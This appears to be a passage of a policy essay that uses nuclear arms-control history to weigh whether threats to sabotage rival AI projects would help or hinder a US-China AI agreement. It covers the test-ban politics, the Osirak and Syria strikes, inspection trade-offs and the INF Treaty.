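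One belief that such coalitions spread is that threats make other countries compliant. Snyder noticed that it tends to come with a contradictory picture of the enemy as both implacable and too weak or timid to resist. Ishiwara Kanji, a Japanese staff officer, thought war with a rapacious United States was inevitable, yet he expected the Americans to stand by while Japan conquered the resources to fight it. Someone who says that China will stop at nothing to dominate AI, but will open its data centers when threatened, makes a similar mistake. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, mostly avoids this mistake by assuming that rivals want to survive, though a coalition selling the policy to Congress might be less careful.

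Snyder's case studies cover five great powers at the height of their expansion. They show how logrolling can produce a self-defeating policy, but not how often governments keep the same interests in check.

Where a program starts may also affect how easily leaders can stop it. Evangelista's *Innovation and the Arms Race* (1989) compared American and Soviet decisions about nuclear weapons. In the United States, researchers and military officers pushed for new weapons "from the bottom." In the Soviet Union, the push came "from the top," usually in response to something foreigners had done.

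If the American pattern applies to AI, a cyber unit or a contractor might develop a means of sabotage before officials adopt a doctrine for it. Chinese leaders could then order a matching program because of what the Americans had built, whatever the White House intended. But China resembles the Soviet Union only loosely, since private companies do much of its AI research. *System on System Competition in Defense Innovation* describes the American and Chinese defense sectors as driving each other.

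### The weapons laboratories and the test ban

The long American debate over banning nuclear tests shows how far institutions with a stake in a weapons program can influence an agreement. The three laboratories that developed the country's nuclear weapons, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, rarely needed a test explosion to find out how a defect had affected an existing weapon. *Preserving the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Under a Comprehensive Test Ban* (Mosher, 1997), a Congressional Budget Office study, reports that the vast majority of underground tests served to develop new designs or prove that newly made weapons worked. A complete ban would therefore have taken away much of the laboratories' purpose.

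In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Medalia's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2009) recounts that the American Joint Chiefs of Staff set four conditions for supporting the treaty: an aggressive program of underground tests, well-funded laboratories, readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere, and better monitoring of the Soviet Union. President Kennedy promised all of this to Senate leaders, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The military had accepted a limit in return for a guarantee that most of the work would go on, and the United States then carried out about 800 underground tests in Nevada.

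Jimmy Carter wanted to ban underground tests as well. Harold Agnew, then director of Los Alamos, later said in Mulkin's interview, *The View from San Diego*, that he and his counterpart at Livermore met Carter for almost two hours and "turned Carter around." Agnew offered the number of enemies he had made as proof. He also said people believed laboratory scientists because they had nothing personal to gain. That may have been true of their salaries, but their institutions had a great deal to lose from a ban.

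Agnew's account shows that the laboratories opposed the ban and had access to the president, but not that they stopped it. Any of several obstacles might have ended the talks. *The Test Ban Challenge* (Burr 2010) lists opposition from the laboratories and the Joint Chiefs, disputes over verification, skeptics in Congress and the collapse of détente. State Department historians add that Britain objected to hosting several monitoring stations and that the Soviet Union refused on-site inspections, then invaded Afghanistan.

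Kincade noted in *Banning nuclear tests* that opponents were also shifting their argument from whether the United States could detect Soviet cheating to whether American weapons would remain reliable. This gave more weight to the judgment of the laboratories, which were the main authority on reliability and also had the most to lose.

In 1992 Congress halted nuclear testing and set a 1996 deadline for a complete ban, but allowed up to 15 more tests to check safety and reliability. This time logrolling helped the ban's supporters, who attached the measure to a bill funding a huge particle accelerator in Texas. George H. W. Bush needed Texas for his reelection, and he signed the bill.

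The next year, White House staff working mostly with the laboratories and the Pentagon prepared a plan for Bill Clinton to carry out all 15 tests. Physics Today pointed out that the people pressing for them had "budgets and careers" at stake. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary put the decision on hold and invited both sides to argue before her. The physicist Frank von Hippel, who argued against the tests, described the meetings in *Working in the White House On Nuclear Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (1995). He thought the case for testing was very weak because the weapons had no known problems to fix. One argument for testing was purely political: the laboratories had insisted for so long on the need for tests that the Senate might reject a ban if nobody carried them out.

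O'Leary decided against testing. Von Hippel's account is an advocate's, but the outcome is not in dispute. It shows that a determined official could overrule the laboratories. He also recalled that the same meeting started a costly program to preserve the laboratories' skills and funding without tests.

### What consent cost

That program became known as stockpile stewardship. Scientists would use powerful computers, lasers and other experiments to study how aging affected nuclear weapons. Congress established the program by law in 1993, and two years later Clinton announced his support for a complete test ban, subject to six safeguards. Under one of them, if the laboratories advised the president that they could no longer vouch for an important weapon, he would be prepared to leave the treaty.

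Spending on nuclear weapons activities had fallen to $3.2 billion in fiscal 1995, but the government requested $4.53 billion for fiscal 2000. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Stockpile Stewardship Charade* called the program a "political payoff" and reported that officials had privately bought the laboratories' consent by promising $4.5 billion a year for ten years. Factories in South Carolina, Missouri and Tennessee soon joined the program, bringing support from their members of Congress. One insider explained that the laboratories alone "could not pull the train." This resembles the logrolling Snyder described, except that the program's supporters were helping a treaty survive.

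The Department of Energy also linked the money to the treaty, saying that stewardship "enables us to enter into" a test ban. It disagreed with the critics about whether the work was technically necessary. The critics believed the government could save about $2.6 billion a year, more than half the budget, by inspecting weapons and remaking worn parts. Mosher estimated smaller savings. He expected the program to cost $61 billion from 1997 to 2010, and his cheapest alternative saved $8.4 billion, mostly by choosing a less expensive source of tritium, a gas used in the weapons. Even that plan partly merged the work of two laboratories, which would have been hard to get their supporters to accept. So at least some of the spending probably paid for consent, but the critics' figure is a high estimate of how much.

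The laboratories' support remained cautious. *Stockpile Stewardship Tests Weapons By Computer, Not Explosions* (Ellis, 1999) reported on a Senate hearing held six days before the vote. The director of Los Alamos told senators he was confident that a fully funded program could maintain the weapons without testing. But he and the other two directors thought it would take another five to ten years to judge how well the program was working, and the director of Sandia asked for stronger safeguards. The government had already spent $28 billion on the program.

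On October 13, 1999, the Senate rejected the treaty, with 48 votes in favor, 51 against and one "present." The treaty fell 19 votes short of the two-thirds it needed. The State Department reported that only four Republicans voted for it.

The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) names doubts about maintaining weapons without tests as an important factor in the treaty's defeat in the Senate. The laboratories had helped to sustain those doubts. But the vote was so close to party lines that many senators would probably have voted the same way after more enthusiastic testimony, and Burr notes that conservative Republicans forced the vote before Clinton had made a serious case. Although the government paid for the laboratories' consent and still lost the treaty, it kept the moratorium on testing, which might have been harder to sustain if the laboratories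 had opposed it.

### Money and missions in the AI rivalry

American spending on the tools of sabotage is growing. In July 2025 Congress provided $1 billion for offensive cyber operations in the Indo-Pacific and $250 million for Cyber Command's work on AI. The intelligence agencies, civilian and military, requested $115.5 billion for fiscal 2026, up from $101.6 billion the year before. These figures don't show how much, if any, of the money would go toward disrupting Chinese AI. Most of it pays for work that would continue under an agreement, including the spying needed to check China's compliance.

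AI companies have a stake in the rivalry too. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Executives also cite China when they want something from the government. In March 2025 OpenAI urged the White House to let American companies train AI on copyrighted material, warning that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could use such data and Americans could not.

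| Group | What it gains from the rivalry | How an agreement might affect it |
|---|---|---|
| American cyber forces | Money and missions | Fewer targets, but possibly new work on verification |
| American AI developers | Government customers and lighter regulation | Slower progress at the frontier, but less pressure to cut corners |
| American chipmakers | Subsidies, offset by lost sales to China | More sales if it eased export controls, fewer if it capped computing power |
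| Chinese chipmakers | State money and customers who can't buy American chips | Stronger foreign competition if it eased export controls |
| Chinese cyber forces | A larger role in deterring the United States | Fewer targets, but possibly new work on verification |

Some Chinese institutions might also lose from a deal. In 2024 China created a separate military Cyberspace Force and a third state fund for the chip industry, worth 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. An AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan followed in January 2025, and that April Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China must become self-reliant in AI. American export controls help the officials who run these programs justify them. If Washington offered to relax the controls in return for inspections, Chinese chipmakers might lose customers, and the security services would have to admit foreign inspectors. Both might therefore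 oppose an offer that benefited China as a whole.

All of this is evidence of interest. Showing influence would require evidence that leaders wanted an agreement, that an agency or company opposed it, and that the leaders gave way because of that opposition. Budgets and contracts cannot provide that evidence. The test-ban records come close for a few decisions, but the laboratories lost one of those arguments outright and had powerful allies in the others.

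Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, is the clearest recent case of a company getting what it wanted. It argued that export controls were helping Chinese competitors such as Huawei, and in December 2025 Trump agreed to let it sell its H200 chips to China, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. Trump had other reasons, including the money and his trade talks with Beijing. But if Nvidia did influence him, it pushed American policy toward more trade with China, and an escalating sabotage threat would endanger that trade.

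A contract also doesn't guarantee that a company will support whatever the Pentagon wants. In February 2026 the Pentagon broke with Anthropic after the company put its principles, or its reputation, ahead of the contract and refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

### Would agencies want to carry out the threat?

Agencies often have good reasons to avoid risky operations. Spies who have broken into a rival's network can keep learning from it for years, but they will probably lose their access if they use it to destroy something. Their superiors would also take much of the blame if an attack failed or started a war.

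In his interview, Agnew says that in the 1960s he helped persuade Kennedy to put electronic locks on nuclear weapons so that nobody could fire them without authorization. The military resisted because it wanted full control of its warheads. His laboratory, which later fought the test ban, was on the cautious side of this dispute, which suggests that institutions care more about their own work and independence than about being aggressive.

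This is a strong objection to the idea that bureaucracies will push a country into attacking, but a weaker one to the idea that they will resist an agreement. An agency can dislike sabotage but still value the money and status that come from preparing for it. A threat that is never carried out would suit such an agency well.

### Can an agreement create its own supporters?

An agreement also creates jobs for people who then want it to last. By 2012 the laboratory directors were saying that stewardship had taught them more about how nuclear weapons work and age than testing had, according to the State Department speech *The Last U.S. Nuclear Test*. The test ban treaty has never entered into force, but it has an international organization that runs a global system for detecting explosions. The organization is small compared with the weapons laboratories. The requested American contribution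 for fiscal 2016 was $33 million (Congressional Research Service, 2016).

A group of supporters this size may not be able to defend an agreement against a popular new weapon. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had been in force for two decades when the Clinton administration proposed to reinterpret it so that the Army could test a new missile defense system. Von Hippel, then working in the White House, found that colleagues gave little weight to warnings that this could endanger further cuts in nuclear weapons. Missile defense had gained a powerful following by then, helped by Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative.

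Concessions that win domestic opponents' support for an agreement can also alarm the other side. India cited the American stewardship program as one justification for its own nuclear tests. If Washington won over its cyber forces by promising to keep their sabotage tools up to date, Beijing might reasonably doubt that the threat had ended.

Paying people in both countries to work together avoids this problem. After the Soviet collapse, the United States tried to help Russia protect its plutonium and uranium from theft, but Russian hardliners suspected that the Americans really wanted access to secret sites. In 1994 the Clinton administration offered Russian officials a visit to an American plutonium site, and Russia opened one of its own in return. Von Hippel and others also proposed letting the two countries' laboratories work with each other directly. The laboratories' program had a budget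 of $15 million for 1995 and $40 million for 1996. About a third of the money went to American laboratory staff, a third to Russians and a third to equipment. The program soon achieved more than the two governments' official one.

The United States and China could likewise fund joint work on verifying where AI chips are and how they are used, which would give some of their best engineers a reason to want an agreement. But the Russian program began after the Cold War, when neither government was threatening to sabotage the other's laboratories. Under a threat of sabotage, security officials on both sides would have good reason to keep those engineers apart, because joint work could reveal targets.

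## Do threatened states hide their projects and race in secret?

A government that fears sabotage can move the threatened work somewhere its rival won't find it. Covert racing (continuing or speeding up a project in secret to escape pressure) could harm negotiated limits more than open defiance, because nobody can bargain over or inspect a project they don't know exists. There is no public record of a state hiding an AI project for fear of sabotage. The closest evidence comes from countries that lost nuclear sites to attacks.

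### Iraq after Osirak

On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed a French-supplied research reactor at Osirak, near Baghdad, before it began operating. According to Dan Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), Saddam Hussein responded that September by bringing back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading nuclear physicist he had imprisoned in 1979, and telling him to build a weapon in secret. Reiter writes that the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* describes a smaller, tenfold increase at Iraq's main nuclear site. The exact figures are uncertain because much of the information about the program comes from former Iraqi scientists who contradict one another.

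The new program was also much harder to detect. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because leaving would have looked like a confession. International inspectors could then confirm that the reactor was in ruins while the real work went on elsewhere. The KGB taught the Iraqis how to disguise and disperse their buildings. An AI agreement could provide similar cover if inspectors visited only the data centers a government had declared.

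Scholars dispute whether Iraq would have sought a bomb without the attack. In 1975 Saddam had publicly called the purchase of the reactor a step toward an Arab atomic weapon, and Reiter reports that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build one. But Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer drew on new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) and concluded that the raid set off a covert weapons program that had not existed before. Until three months after the attack, Iraq had no staff, budget or organization dedicated to making a bomb. USC Dornsife quotes her description of the earlier effort as "both directionless and disorganized."

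Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Jeremy Tamsett, whose defense of the raid Reiter considers the best, argued that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which proved too difficult. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that the new route was slower, but she thinks Iraq was on the verge of success by 1991. Reiter doubts that the reactor would have helped much. Estimates of its potential plutonium output ranged from about one kilogram a year (the CIA) to eight (Israel), and even a sophisticated bomb needs about five. French technicians also worked there continuously and would probably have noticed any diversion.

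Saddam would probably have tried for a bomb sooner or later, given what he had already said and ordered. The 1981 raid's effect on secrecy is clearer than its effect on timing. Before the raid, foreigners were inside Iraq's most worrying nuclear site every day. The United States and its allies had limited success when they bombed Iraq's nuclear program in 1991 because they did not know which facilities existed or where they were.

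### Syria and the wider record

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar, in eastern Syria, which American intelligence later identified as a nearly finished reactor built with North Korean help. Syria denied that it was a reactor, cleared the site and put up another building. It let inspectors in once, in 2008, and then refused to let them return. Syria became more secretive but did not race, since no confirmed evidence has emerged that it built another reactor.

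Civil war broke out in 2011, so the world never learned what a stable Syrian government would have done in the long run. Israel's silence may also have helped. Israel did not publicly admit to the attack until 2018, which let President Bashar al-Assad pretend there was nothing to avenge.

In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011) examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. They found that peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's program. Wartime attacks achieved less, often because the attackers missed or did not know where the important sites were. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, on Iraq and Syria. The more encouraging finding, that peacetime attacks cause some delay, therefore rests on two countries that reacted very differently.

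Both countries had concentrated their facilities in one place and relied heavily on foreign help. Fuhrmann and Kreps also credit the Osirak raid with making France unwilling to keep supplying Iraq. Reiter is less sure, because a month before the attack France had elected a president who favored tighter controls on nuclear exports.

This record also has a selection effect. Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, found that states are more likely to attack a nuclear program if they expect its owner to behave aggressively. Such governments may be more inclined to hide and rebuild their programs however other states treat them, which would make attacks look more counterproductive than they are.

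In the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the result of an attack depends on how advanced the program is. A country that has barely started may decide that rebuilding is too expensive. One that has mastered the technology can rebuild quickly, and its officials have more invested in doing so. She offers this as a plausible hypothesis because there are too few cases to establish it. If it holds for AI, China belongs with the advanced countries. It has its own engineers and many competing companies, and it depends on other countries mainly for chips.

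### When inspection exposes a target

Hiding a project can also protect it, which complicates negotiating inspections. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) conclude that states seldom agree to limit their weapons, even when doing so would save both sides money, because inspectors checking for banned weapons may also learn how to attack the country more effectively. The usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, is incomplete because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere.

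In their mathematical model, a deal requires that the inspecting state see enough to make cheating not worth the risk, but not so much that it would rather attack than keep the deal. Sometimes its own spies and satellites provide enough information that the two sides need no inspectors. Otherwise they have to find a level of access that meets both conditions, and there may not be one.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a state that threatens sabotage insists on at least a 60 percent chance of catching a secret AI project. It values a lasting agreement at 50, a successful attack at 100 and a failed attack at zero. It will therefore keep the agreement only if an attack has less than a 50 percent chance of success.

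| Access under the agreement | Chance of catching a secret project | Chance that an attack succeeds | Chance that an attack succeeds with better sabotage tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spies only | 35 percent | 20 percent | 40 percent |
| Inspectors at declared data centers | 70 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| Inspectors anywhere, at any time | 95 percent | 80 percent | 90 percent |

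At first, inspecting declared data centers can catch cheating without making an attack too tempting. Then the threatening state improves its sabotage tools, and any inspections thorough enough to catch cheating also make an attack too tempting. The deal is no longer possible, even though the targeted state is no angrier and has not changed its view of its rival's character.

MAIM's supporters could reply that better tools also make cheating riskier, because a state caught cheating would lose more. If that let the threatening state accept a 30 percent chance of detection, satellites and spies would be enough. But an agreement without inspectors can cover only what satellites and spies can detect.

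Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in several real negotiations. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build and were easy to spot. They failed to limit air forces, partly because civilian factories could switch to making bombers. Checking those factories would have required inspectors, and Britain feared inspectors would discover how low its military stocks had fallen.

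Inspections can sometimes be designed to verify compliance without exposing other secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting American and Soviet inspectors visit any missile-related site at any time, but American officials later realized that they could not accept this themselves. The treaty the two countries signed in 1987 instead let inspectors monitor one production plant, using a sensor that detected whether a departing missile was of the banned type but revealed nothing about the design of other missiles.

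Nobody found such a solution for Iraq in the 1990s. To be sure that Saddam had given up his banned weapons, UN inspectors needed to search his palaces and question the Special Security Office, which was in charge of hiding the weapons programs. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him. The United States was trying to get him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

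Most of the inspections that Iraq obstructed involved these sensitive places. Iraq had suspended its banned programs by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

### Iran since June 2025

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. According to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026), the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran's parliament voted within days to suspend cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the agency's inspectors have not seen the bombed sites since.

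They also cannot verify what happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, has said this could be enough for up to ten bombs. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) reports that Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan shortly before the attack, and that inspectors planned to visit on the day the bombing began. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

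A second war began on February 28, 2026, when American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that this war also damaged nuclear facilities, and that at a UN Security Council meeting in October, Grossi urged Iran to grant immediate access. In November Iran told the agency that inspection talks could not proceed amid "persistent, explicit, and public threats" from the American president. It also complained that Washington was offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear program.

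On November 19 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical problem was keeping inspectors away. The only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr, an undamaged power plant. Iran's ambassador said that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

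Iran's explanation for refusing inspections is unusually relevant to MAIM because Iran cites threats of further attack as well as the attacks themselves. But a government secretly building a bomb would say the same thing. Iran had already restricted inspectors in 2021, and the return of UN sanctions in September 2025 gave it another grievance. It says it will resume full inspections when conditions permit. The only way to test that promise would be to withdraw the threats, which Washington may be unwilling to do while the uranium is missing.

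### How well could a state hide an AI project?

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think AI would be much harder to inspect than uranium. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), they studied how a technology's civilian uses affect attempts to control its military uses. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. A technology is in this zone if its civilian and military versions look alike and both the economy and the armed forces use it widely. The resemblance makes cheating easy to disguise, and the wide use means inspectors would see too many other secrets.

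Nuclear technology is easier to inspect than AI because it is more isolated. An inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about a country's conventional forces, but inspectors checking an advanced AI model might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how the government uses it.

Vaynman and Volpe believe that governments can make military and civilian versions of a technology easier to tell apart. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in underground silos and kept the space rockets above ground, which made the two easy to distinguish. Governments could similarly run military AI on separate networks and distinctive hardware. But a state that feared sabotage might prefer to mix military and civilian computing so that a rival could not attack one without the other.

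MAIM requires rivals to watch each other closely, and *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) gives four reasons they might fail. Chips and data centers may be poor guides to progress, because better algorithms can matter as much. China's DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that had cost far less than competing American models. A breakthrough might also come too quickly for spies to report it in time, and there may be too many laboratories to watch. Finally, spying on a rival's AI is hard to distinguish from stealing it, so the spying could itself raise tensions.

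Arnold adds that a threatened state would have good reason to spread disinformation understating its progress. Rivals could also overestimate a state's ambitions. In one of his hypotheticals, American intelligence sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and mistakes this for a bid for superintelligence.

Giant data centers are much harder to conceal than algorithms. The largest use around a gigawatt of electricity, roughly the output of a big nuclear reactor. The research group Epoch AI tracks their construction with satellite images and public permits. Vaynman and Volpe themselves expect AI breakthroughs to remain fairly visible, because private companies lead the field and have commercial reasons to publicize their work. Breakthroughs would become less visible if governments took over the leading projects, or if companies stopped releasing their best models.

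Data centers resemble the battleships of the 1920s, which American officials considered "easy to count and difficult to hide." But anyone who saw a battleship knew what it was for, whereas a satellite image can show how big a data center is but not whether its chips are serving customers or automating AI research. A threatening state can therefore use the images to find possible targets, but not to tell which ones are dangerous.

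An agreement to cap the size of data centers might therefore need few inspectors, while a limit on automated research would need many. The trade-off would still be milder than it was in Iraq. A rival probably already knows where the largest data centers are, so inspectors would reveal fewer new targets than they did when they entered Saddam's palaces. Engineers might also design an equivalent of the missile sensor that would confirm what kind of work a chip was doing without revealing the code.

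A state threatened with sabotage could split its computing among many smaller or underground sites. This would be expensive and would probably slow its research, so for now the state seems more likely to hide what happens inside its data centers than the buildings themselves. Hiding a project would become easier if developers eventually stop needing giant data centers, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect.

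### How Chinese firms responded to chip controls

In October 2022 the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. Some Chinese companies had already bought large supplies, including High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded DeepSeek, which had acquired about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Others ordered billions of dollars' worth of the weaker chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the new rules, until Washington restricted those too.

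Smugglers also supplied China with AI chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that they brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024. The wide range indicates that outsiders could see little of the trade. Meanwhile, Huawei expanded production of its own AI chips, and Beijing encouraged Chinese companies to buy them. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that the controls have not stopped China from approaching rough parity with the United States.

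The secrecy mostly concerned where the chips came from. Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, kept releasing models that anyone could download and publishing papers on how they made them. A company that has evaded export controls needs to hide its suppliers, but it can still gain customers and prestige by showing what it has built.

Export controls deny a country new supplies but leave its existing data centers running, so companies have little reason to conceal them. A sabotage threat would put those data centers and the research inside them at risk, so the incentive to hide both would be much stronger.

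China's response to the controls could still make it harder to use sabotage threats to win an agreement. Dependence on foreign suppliers was one reason the strikes on Iraq and Syria had some success, and China is reducing its dependence. Smuggling has also made it harder for outsiders to know how many advanced chips China has. An agreement to track chips would have to start with that number, and Chinese companies might have to admit to buying smuggled chips to provide it.

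## Did NATO missiles and Star Wars bring the Soviet Union to terms?

In 1983 NATO carried out a threat to put new nuclear missiles in Western Europe. Four years later the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all its missiles of the same kind and let American inspectors check. Believers in pressure cite the resulting Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty as proof that threats lead to agreements. Skeptics think the missiles and Ronald Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear attack frightened Moscow and delayed a deal it wanted for other reasons. Historians can now check parts of both accounts against Politburo records and memoirs.

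### Missiles with an offer attached

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* cites a former Central Committee official who recalled that a handful of defense chiefs approved it. Missile factories and design bureaus had pushed for it, and nobody asked outside experts what it might provoke.

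In December 1979 NATO announced plans to deploy 572 American missiles in Europe (108 Pershing IIs and 464 cruise missiles). It also backed an American offer to negotiate limits on both sides' missiles, and said it would reconsider how many it needed in light of the results. Historians call this the dual-track decision. The European Leadership Network's *The Demise of the INF Treaty* (2019) describes NATO as willing to "halt, modify or reverse" the deployment if the talks succeeded. That willingness had limits at first, because an internal NATO report had said in September that arms control should complement the new missiles, not replace them. In November 1981 Reagan made the trade explicit by offering to cancel the entire deployment if Moscow scrapped its SS-20s and the older missiles they were replacing. Some of the American officials who drafted this "zero option" expected Moscow to refuse.

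The Soviet Union did refuse, but in December 1982 its new leader, Yuri Andropov, offered to cut his missiles in Europe to 162, the number Britain and France had, if NATO deployed none of its new ones. The threat of deployment had therefore produced a concession, though not one NATO would accept. The first American missiles arrived in November 1983, and the Soviet negotiators walked out.

The Soviets agreed to return to negotiations in January 1985, while the ailing Konstantin Chernenko was in charge. Talks resumed that March, one day after the Communist Party chose Mikhail Gorbachev to succeed him. The change of leader may explain the treaty, but not the decision to resume talks, which came before it.

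Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty on December 8, 1987. It banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. By then the United States had deployed a little over 400 of the 572 missiles, and the Soviet Union had about 400 SS-20s in service. The two countries destroyed many more than that because the treaty also covered older types, spares and missiles in storage. *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), a collection of declassified documents from the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, gives the totals.

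| Missiles destroyed | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range (1,000 to 5,500 km) | 889 | 677 |
| Shorter-range (500 to 1,000 km) | 957 | 169 |
| Total | 1,846 | 846 |

### Star Wars and Reykjavik

On March 23, 1983, Reagan called for defenses that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete." The proposal became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics nicknamed Star Wars. According to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, American conservatives imagined a leak-proof shield, while liberals saw a dangerous but mostly rhetorical bid for advantage. Gorbachev worried that SDI would put offensive weapons in space and make an American first strike possible.

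At his meeting with Reagan in Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev offered to accept the zero option for Europe and to stop insisting that British and French missiles count, but only as part of a package that also halved long-range weapons and confined SDI research to the laboratory. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without a deal. In *National Security Decision Directive 260*, which the State Department has published, Reagan complained that the package was aimed at "killing the US Strategic Defense Initiative."

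Four months later, the Soviet Union stopped insisting on a package deal and offered a separate agreement on the European missiles. Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev made the main argument for this in a memorandum of February 25, 1987, and it had little to do with SDI. Yakovlev thought that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened Reagan and that the American right was growing stronger, so Moscow needed a bold move to get any treaty before Reagan left office. The Soviet Union was also about to resume nuclear testing, and a new peace initiative would limit the damage to its image in Europe.

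The Politburo agreed the next day. In its minutes, which are in the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments*, Gorbachev fumes about "American insolence" and the veteran diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposes taking the SS-20s out of the package, though he calls this a step backward. Fear of SDI had faded by then. Gorbachev had told his colleagues in March 1986 to stop being afraid of it, and the physicists Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev did not believe it would work.

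The two kinds of American pressure had different results. NATO was willing to trade away its missiles, and they became part of a treaty, but Reagan's refusal to trade away SDI held up that treaty for months. It also complicated the treaty Gorbachev wanted most, a deep cut in long-range weapons, which the two countries did not sign until 1991. Reagan did offer to share the shield once it existed, but Gorbachev didn't believe him. Long-range weapons would have been harder to negotiate over in any case, so SDI was not the only cause of the delay.

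### The case that pressure worked

George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, thought NATO had to begin its own missile buildup before a treaty was possible, because Moscow would not otherwise reduce its SS-20s. The historian Stephan Kieninger stresses that Shultz wanted diplomacy alongside the missiles.

Soviet sources support much of this. Gorbachev called the Pershing IIs "a gun pressed to our temple" because he believed they could destroy the Soviet leadership within minutes. American specialists said the missiles lacked the range and accuracy to do that, but he never accepted it. In January 1986 he announced a plan, drafted by the Soviet General Staff, to abolish all nuclear weapons. One purpose of the plan was to get rid of the Pershing IIs, and many officers supported the INF Treaty for the same reason. It is hard to imagine Moscow conceding so much to remove missiles that NATO had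 only talked about deploying.

A smaller threat also seems to have worked. In April 1987 Shultz told Gorbachev that unless the treaty covered a new Soviet missile called the Oka, the United States would deploy something similar in Europe, and Gorbachev gave up the Oka.

This explanation would be hard to sustain if documents showed that Soviet leaders had decided to give up the SS-20s before NATO's missiles arrived. Such evidence might be in the General Staff's archives, which are still closed. But Soviet officers had begun to doubt the value of nuclear war in Europe long before NATO's decision. Official doctrine called for troops to advance 150 kilometers a day. General Staff studies in 1968 and 1972 found that troops on a nuclear battlefield could not advance even 50, and that most would die of radiation poisoning.

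Gorbachev also conceded more than the missiles in Europe can readily explain. He agreed to destroy the SS-20s in Asia, and he offered inspections so intrusive that the Americans backed away from them. Anatoly Dobrynin, the longtime Soviet ambassador in Washington, wrote in his memoirs that "Reagan's belligerence backfired." He thought it had made the old leadership dig in for a long confrontation.

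### The case for economic decline

Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) argue in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* that the Soviet Union retreated because it could no longer afford to compete. Its growth had been slowing since 1960, and the rate fell by half between 1975 and 1980. Defense took 15 to 20 percent of the economy, at least four times the American share. In 1987 the country made 51,000 personal computers, while the United States made more than 8 million.

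A week before Reykjavik, Gorbachev warned the Politburo that they would lose a new round of the arms race "because we are already at the limit of our capabilities." Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, told Shultz at the signing summit that the Soviet Union was in trouble, which was why it had made "such a lopsided deal on INF."

American pressure and Soviet poverty overlap as explanations, because competing with the Americans made the arms race expensive. But the Soviet decline began well before Reagan took office. Soviet leaders ruled out invading Poland in 1980–81 as beyond their means, and in 1982 Leonid Brezhnev lectured his commanders about controlling military spending.

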